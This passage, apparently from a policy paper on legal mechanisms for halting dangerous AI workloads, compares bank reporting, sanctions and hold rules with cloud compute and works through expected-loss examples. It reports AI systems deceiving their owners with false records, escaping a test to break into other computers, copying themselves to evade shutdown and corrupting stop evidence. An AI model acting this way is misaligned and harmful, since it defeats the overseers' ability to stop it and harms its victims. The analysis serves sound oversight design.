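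An operator could then ask the High Court to change or cancel the measures, and the court could order compensation. This right applies when officials use their powers against a suspected offense, but the amendment doesn't clearly extend it to an operator that obeys the minister's first order. An operator that complies could therefore have a weaker claim to compensation than one that forces officials to step in. The amendment also doesn't specify who would pay, or whether customers could apply.

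The amendment contains no express immunity, although a shutdown could interrupt every business that uses the data center. An operator that obeyed an order could tell those customers that the law required it to act. If it stopped a suspicious system before receiving an order, it could rely only on its contracts.

Eleven other members of Parliament supported the amendment: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent. Parliament's record shows that the House of Commons had not considered the amendment as of June 3, 2026.

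### Why cutting the power may not work

If a company couldn't or wouldn't stop a dangerous AI system, the government might consider cutting off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, argues that US officials couldn't lawfully do this fast enough. The paper treats a power cut as the last of six responses because a cut is the least precise and most costly.

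| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it or cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud operator | It has credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
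| Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses or officials can't reach it, and a court order takes time |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | Officials miss one of the connections, or lack clear legal authority |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system moves abroad |

Data centers have backup power, which in two recent events kept them running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues therefore regard a power cut as a weak backstop and a court order as the realistic way to force a shutdown. They also accept that cutting the power won't work on a system that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it and issue an order.

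The main example is a mid-sized company that adapts a frontier model for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data center. The system breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments from them. It also gives its owner false records, so the owner notices nothing. The model's developer licensed it to the company but can't control this copy.

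Lieu's bill would do little here. The company using the system may earn less than $500 million from it, and the data center only provides space and power. The developer may be big enough for the bill to cover, but it can't switch off the copy. Sobel's amendment would cover the data center if the same thing happened in Britain, but it might not cover this system. It applies to AI that someone has made available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, and hospitals that a system has broken into are not its users in any ordinary sense.

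Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals specify who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to carry out the decision. This criticism is only partly fair to Lieu's bill and Sobel's amendment. The bill requires a working switch and government checks on whether the company used it, and the amendment requires equipment and regular exercises. But neither covers how officials would find a system whose location they didn't know, or how they would cut every network connection to a building whose operator refused to help.

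If a developer, cloud operator or data center stopped the system voluntarily, most of these delays would be avoided. Colgan and colleagues list commercial and legal concerns among the reasons a developer might be unwilling to act. A liability shield could reduce the legal concerns for the companies it covered, but in Colgan and colleagues' main example it would not help until someone discovered that the records were false.

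## Which parts of the bank rules would work for compute

The table sets the bank cases beside the first attempts to stop AI systems.

| Case | Trigger | Act | Time limit | Shield | Penalty for inaction | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US suspicious activity report | Conduct, judged by the bank | Report | 30 or 60 days to file | Suits over the report | Fines | Reports of little use |
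| US sanctions block | Name on a list | Hold property | None | Good-faith reliance on the rules | Strict liability | Wrong person, or refusal of a lawful customer |
| British consent rule | Bank's suspicion | Report and hold | 7 working days, then 31 days or more if refused | Good-faith report; contract term for the delay | Prosecution | Innocent payment delayed |
| US hold for older customers | Reasonable belief in exploitation | Hold | Up to 55 business days | Three industry rules; customers' suits in some states | None | Genuine payment delayed |
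| Bank of America filter, 2020–21 | Automated flags | Freeze account | None | None | Cost of paying false claims | Honest claimants locked out |
| Canadian order, 2022 | Conduct, mostly identified by police | Freeze and report | None set; lasted 9 days | Complying with the order | None in the order | Joint account holders cut off |
| Google and Railway, 2026 | Automated action on many accounts | Suspend account | None | Contract only | None known | Legitimate business shut down |
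| Order to Anthropic, 2026 | User's nationality | Bar foreigners | None set; lasted 18 days | None apparent | Civil and criminal penalties | Permitted users cut off |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Government order after an incident | Slow or shut down a model | None | None | Up to $20 million a day | Untested |

A cloud operator would need protection for halting a customer immediately on its own suspicion, and two of these cases come close to providing it. Some US states protect brokerages that delay an older customer's payment in good faith, and a British bank can rely on an unwritten contract term while it waits for consent. Neither involves cutting off a service that other people are using.

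Several authors have compared bank rules with the regulation of computing. Egan and Heim drew on the BSA for their proposed identity checks, and GZERO Media's *Banking rules are coming to AI* made the same comparison when the Commerce Department proposed its cloud rule in 2024. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes that operators report suspicious activity and refuse large amounts of computing to unverified customers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the oversight of AI inference with bank monitoring, drug side-effect reporting and aviation safety reporting. Ansari finds bank monitoring the closest in structure, because it also works through regulated firms that handle huge numbers of small transactions, but concludes that none of the three fits exactly. This work mostly covers identity checks, records and reporting, and less often covers who pays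 for a mistaken halt.

### A shield for reports

The reporting shield would be the easiest part to copy. A report does not stop the workload, so a mistaken one does little damage by itself. Amazon told officials about the weakness in Fable 5 without a shield designed for such reports, but a smaller operator with fewer lawyers might not have reported it. Congress could protect disclosures to one named agency. It could avoid most Fourth Amendment problems by not requiring operators to search customers' data.

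The SAR shield blocks only private lawsuits, so a bank that reports late can still give its regulator evidence for a fine. Rules for compute could go further by following aviation. Ansari cites a proposal to separate reporting AI incidents from liability for them, and to have a body independent of both the companies and their regulator investigate, as in aviation. Otherwise companies may suppress reports, or regulators may use them for political ends.

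The best reason to hesitate before giving compute operators the same immunity as banks is that operators may compete with their customers. Banks rarely compete with the people they report, but Heim and colleagues point out that many leading AI companies either run large clouds or partner closely with a company that does. An operator could report a rival's training run in the hope of delaying it, and under the absolute immunity that most US courts give banks, the rival would have no remedy. A good-faith condition on immunity therefore makes more sense for operators than for banks.

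Operators would also need to know what to report. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from a Georgetown University research center, points out that under the 2024 proposal the Commerce Department would have to decide what counted as a large model and which models had "potential capabilities" for malicious cyber activity. Lu notes that the draft's examples of malicious activity included generating misinformation, which almost any large language model can do. If Congress combined such a vague trigger with a full shield and a penalty for missed reports, operators would have good reason to report nearly every large customer.

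A threshold based on the amount of computing would be clearer. Ansari concludes from banking that regulators should keep adjusting such thresholds. The US record is less encouraging, since Congress is still debating whether to raise the $10,000 threshold for cash reports. Computing thresholds would go out of date faster than cash thresholds as training methods improve.

The reporting deadline would have to be much shorter than a bank's 30 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The act covers only developers. A California bill, S.B. 1047, would have put duties on cloud operators too, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

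### Blocking customers on a list

With a list, the government decides which customers are a concern, and US operators already follow OFAC's sanctions list. Egan and Heim propose that operators check their largest customers against that list and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations. Operators would also look for warning signs, such as unclear funding or a request for far more computing than today's leading models need.

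This screening should cost much less per dollar of business than a bank's. Egan and Heim expected most customers to use far less computing than their proposed threshold and frontier developers to use far more, with few in between. Orders that large cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team, so the operator already knows the customer. For other customers, Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. The operator would cut off anyone who reached the threshold without completing the checks.

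However, a list helps only once the government knows whom to put on it. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated OpenAI test, and about 700 of them broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. No government would have put OpenAI on a list of dangerous customers beforehand, and the first sign of trouble was the agents' behavior.

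The other weakness is that models can be copied. A listed person can't spend a blocked $40,000 through another bank, but an identical copy of a halted model can keep running on another company's machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists finding the hardware as one of the tasks in an emergency shutdown, and warns that a shutdown becomes much harder once a system has spread to personal computers. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves across the internet. If a developer has published a model's files, anyone with a suitable computer can run it without an operator.

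A list still suits this problem better than a warning to one operator, because every operator receives it at the same time. Operators could also warn one another, as banks may under section 314(b), but Egan and Heim caution that antitrust law may restrict this sharing between competitors. They suggest official guidance or a statute to permit it, and techniques that let two companies identify the customers they share without revealing the rest.

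### A hold with a deadline

A short hold gives people time to find out what a workload is doing. Heim and colleagues suggest that an operator could slow or limit a suspicious workload until someone has reviewed it, and compare this to a bank flagging a payment. They also expect operators to ask customers for an explanation, as banks do. A frontier developer usually has an account manager it can call, so it should be able to clear up many misunderstandings within hours.

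The evidence may also be available quickly, at least where the operator sells access to a model. According to Ansari, Google's cloud keeps prompts and answers for 60 days when customers use certain advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, so investigators could read what the suspicious customer had asked. An operator that only rents out chips would have no such record.

But a delay affects payments and computing services differently. A payment that arrives three days late is normally still worth the same amount, although Jayesh Shah's dispute with HSBC shows that the delay itself can do harm. A halted service fails its users immediately and may take hours to restart after the operator lifts the halt. Google restored Railway's access in less than 20 minutes, but the main outage lasted about eight hours.

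Pausing a training run is more like freezing money, because the developer can carry on afterwards. If a developer rents 10,000 chips at a hypothetical $2 an hour each, a 72-hour hold wastes $1.44 million of computing, plus any work since the last saved copy, though an operator could refund the rent. But a hold is usually less urgent for training, which normally has no outside users. A finished model in use is the workload most likely to be causing harm right now, and it is also the most expensive kind to interrupt by mistake. A statute could allow long holds on training and much shorter ones on inference.

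A statute would also have to specify whether a hold ends if officials do not respond, as in Britain, or the system stays off, as under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements for stopping a system in only seven. None fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system could run again. A statute could provide for a return in stages, as happened with Anthropic's models in June and July 2026. The operator would restore a few connections and monitor them closely before restoring the rest.

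### A penalty for failing to stop

A shield makes it safer to act but doesn't give anyone a reason to act. For more than a decade after 1972, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements and few banks complied, according to Egan and Heim. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Perez describes a similar failure to act in Boston's transit system. In February 2026, a man's clothing caught in an escalator, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes although anyone could have pressed the stop button. He died ten days later. The riders were untrained strangers, unlike a cloud operator's staff, but permission to stop the escalator wasn't enough to make them do it.

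Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. This probably exaggerates how rarely people intervene, because a stop that prevents the harm never becomes an incident. When AI caused economic or social harm and somebody could have stopped it, what was missing was mostly the legal authority to do so. For physical harm and for agents, it was mostly the technical ability. A fine for failing to stop an agent would do little good if the operator had no means of stopping it.

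Penalties also affect how cautious a shielded operator becomes. Let *p* be the chance that a workload is dangerous, *S* the total loss from stopping a harmless one, and *H* the harm averted by stopping a dangerous one. Leaving the workload running costs society *pH* on average, while stopping it costs (1 − *p*)*S*. Society should therefore stop it when

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *H*)

A fully shielded operator makes a different calculation. It loses its own revenue from the workload, *r*, whether or not the workload is dangerous, and it risks a penalty, *F*, only if it leaves a dangerous one running. It stops when *pF* is greater than *r*, or when

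*p* > *r* / *F*

With invented values of $10 million for *S*, $100 million for *H*, $0.2 million for *r* and $20 million for *F*, society should stop the workload if the chance of danger is above about 9 percent. The operator will stop it if the chance is above 1 percent, because most of the cost of a mistaken stop falls on the customer and the customer's users.

A penalty of $2.2 million would raise the operator's threshold to 9 percent. But the right penalty depends on the harm. If a dangerous workload would do $10 billion of damage, society should stop it at a probability of about 0.1 percent, and the operator would do the same only if the penalty were about $200 million. With a fixed penalty of $20 million, the operator stops too many workloads that could do moderate harm and too few that could cause a catastrophe. A very large penalty may not help with a small operator, which can't lose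 more than it owns.

Another way to correct the threshold is to make the operator pay part of the customer's loss. If the operator owes *L* for each mistaken stop, it stops a workload when *p* is above (*r* + *L*) / (*F* + *L*), the same formula as for SARs with lost revenue in place of the filing cost. With the $20 million penalty, an *L* of about $1.8 million gives the 9 percent threshold. The operator would cover less than a fifth of the $10 million loss, and the government could pay the rest. If the government paid all of it, customers would be no worse off, but the operator would still stop workloads at 1 percent.

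Legislators could also penalize failures within an operator's control, such as leaving alerts unread, not maintaining a working off switch or ignoring an order. Egan and Heim recommend substantial penalties for deliberate violations of their scheme, alongside coaching from regulators. This approach would avoid punishing an operator for a reasonable judgment that proved wrong. But an operator that knew it would never be penalized for a bad judgment might take less care in making decisions.

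### How many stops would be mistakes

Even very accurate software would mostly stop harmless workloads, because dangerous ones are likely to be rare. Suppose operators run 100,000 workloads, of which 10 are dangerous, and their software detects 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It produces 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly 8 percent of the alerts are correct.

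With the same values for *S* and *H*, stopping all 109 workloads averts $900 million of harm but causes $1 billion of losses, so ignoring the software would have been slightly better for society. The shielded operators would still stop all of them, because they would give up about $22 million in revenue to avoid $180 million in penalties.

Human review changes the result. If engineers clear 90 of the false alarms and uphold all the correct ones, the mistaken stops cost $100 million, while the harm averted is still $900 million. At a hypothetical $800 for a day's work on each alert, the reviews would cost less than $90,000. However, a dangerous workload may do its damage before the engineer finishes the review.

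The same arithmetic applies to banks, but they have far more experience with it. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) puts SAR filings in fiscal 2024 at about 12,870 a day. A bank can test new software on a long record of past cases, although *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) cautions that laundering is a small fraction of all transactions and that the labels on supposedly innocent ones may be unreliable. A cloud operator might have no confirmed dangerous workload in its records, in which case the 90 percent detection rate in the example would be little more than a guess.

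Monitoring software that learns from data adds a legal problem. Older bank systems flag a payment because it matches a known indicator, such as a deposit just under $10,000. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) explains that newer AI systems flag behavior that resembles patterns in their data, often with no stable definition of what is suspicious. A judge can check whether a workload met a written rule much more easily than whether the software was right that it resembled a pattern in its data.

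Operators may have only a few hundred customers large enough to train a frontier model, so unlike banks they can have a senior engineer look at each one. That doesn't help with a dangerous agent running on a handful of rented chips. For such cases, Ansari's comparison with drug safety may be more useful, since regulators run drug-safety reporting systems themselves and search many minor complaints for a few severe ones. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its computers before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so victims may be a better source of alerts than the operator's own software.

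### Secrecy toward the customer

Banks keep their reports secret so that suspects won't move their money or destroy evidence. A cloud customer could react just as fast, since copying a one-terabyte model to another company's machines takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. It therefore makes sense for an operator that has reported a workload to say nothing to the customer while officials decide what to do.

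Once the operator halts the workload, the customer knows that something is wrong, and keeping the reason secret mainly stops an innocent customer from resolving the problem. Because HSBC stayed silent, Shah could not tell Zimbabwe's central bank what British investigators suspected. The US rule for older customers is a better model, because the brokerage must explain its hold within two business days. A cloud customer would need an explanation within hours. The operator could say which workload it halted and what the workload appeared to be doing, without revealing exactly how it noticed.

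An AI agent may have access to its owner's email and control panel, so a written warning could reach the agent before any person saw it. Perez points out that a capable system can work against the mechanisms meant to stop it and corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it. It would be safer to phone a named person, and to copy the machine's memory before contacting anyone.

If the shield required good faith, a judge would also need to see the operator's report, so the law couldn't copy the strict secrecy that covers SARs.

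### One alert under three designs

Suppose a company that sells appointment-booking software runs an AI agent on rented machines. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the operator's software detects the agent trying passwords on thousands of outside computers. The agent may be attacking them, or the company may be running a security test with the owners' permission. The chance that the agent is dangerous is about 8 percent, as in the earlier example. If it is dangerous, it will do $100 million of damage by Wednesday night unless somebody stops it. A mistaken halt costs the company and its users $500,000 a day.

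Under a rule that only shields reports, the operator reports the agent by noon and can't be sued for doing so. The operator would have only its contract to justify a halt, so its lawyers advise leaving the agent running. If officials don't act before Wednesday night, the expected loss is 8 percent of $100 million, or $8 million. A harmless customer loses nothing and never learns of the report.

**Shielded 72-hour hold.** The operator stops the agent on Monday morning, reports it and phones the company. If the agent is harmless, which is 92 percent likely, the hold costs at most $1.5 million, which adds up to about $1.4 million to the expected loss. The hold expires on Thursday morning. If investigators have identified only half of the dangerous agents by then, the others resume and do their damage, which raises the expected loss by $4 million to about $5.4 million. The hold is therefore better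 than the report, even though an 8 percent chance of danger is too low to justify a $10 million stop.

This result depends on the losses building up slowly. If customers left on the first day and the company lost the whole $10 million at once, the expected loss would be about $13 million, and reporting alone would be better. Cutting the agent off from strangers' computers, but not from the company's own users, might reduce the cost of a mistake to a fraction of either figure. Investigators might also need more than 72 hours, since OpenAI took four days to trace the attack on Hugging Face. Britain's system would allow for this by letting a judge approve extensions.

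**Duty to obey a named order.** The operator has no duty to act on Monday. On Tuesday a victim complains to a government agency, which traces the attack to an account on the operator's machines and orders the operator to halt it. The operator obeys within minutes, and a shield protects it without anyone reviewing its judgment. If half the damage is done by then and victims complain in time in only half of the dangerous cases, the expected loss is $6 million. Few harmless agents would be stopped, because owners who had agreed to a test wouldn't complain.

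According to Perez, no US law written for AI lets officials issue such an order. Perez proposes an emergency power over the infrastructure that AI systems run on. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a narrower power that would let a regulator direct an operator to pause or end service to a customer that broke their scheme's rules.

Which design does best here depends on the invented numbers, but the designs can also be combined. The operator could hold the agent on Monday and report it, and officials would then have until Thursday to replace the hold with an order or let it lapse. If officials always decided correctly in time, the expected loss would fall to about $1.4 million. The order could also go to every other operator, in case the agent had copied itself before Monday morning.
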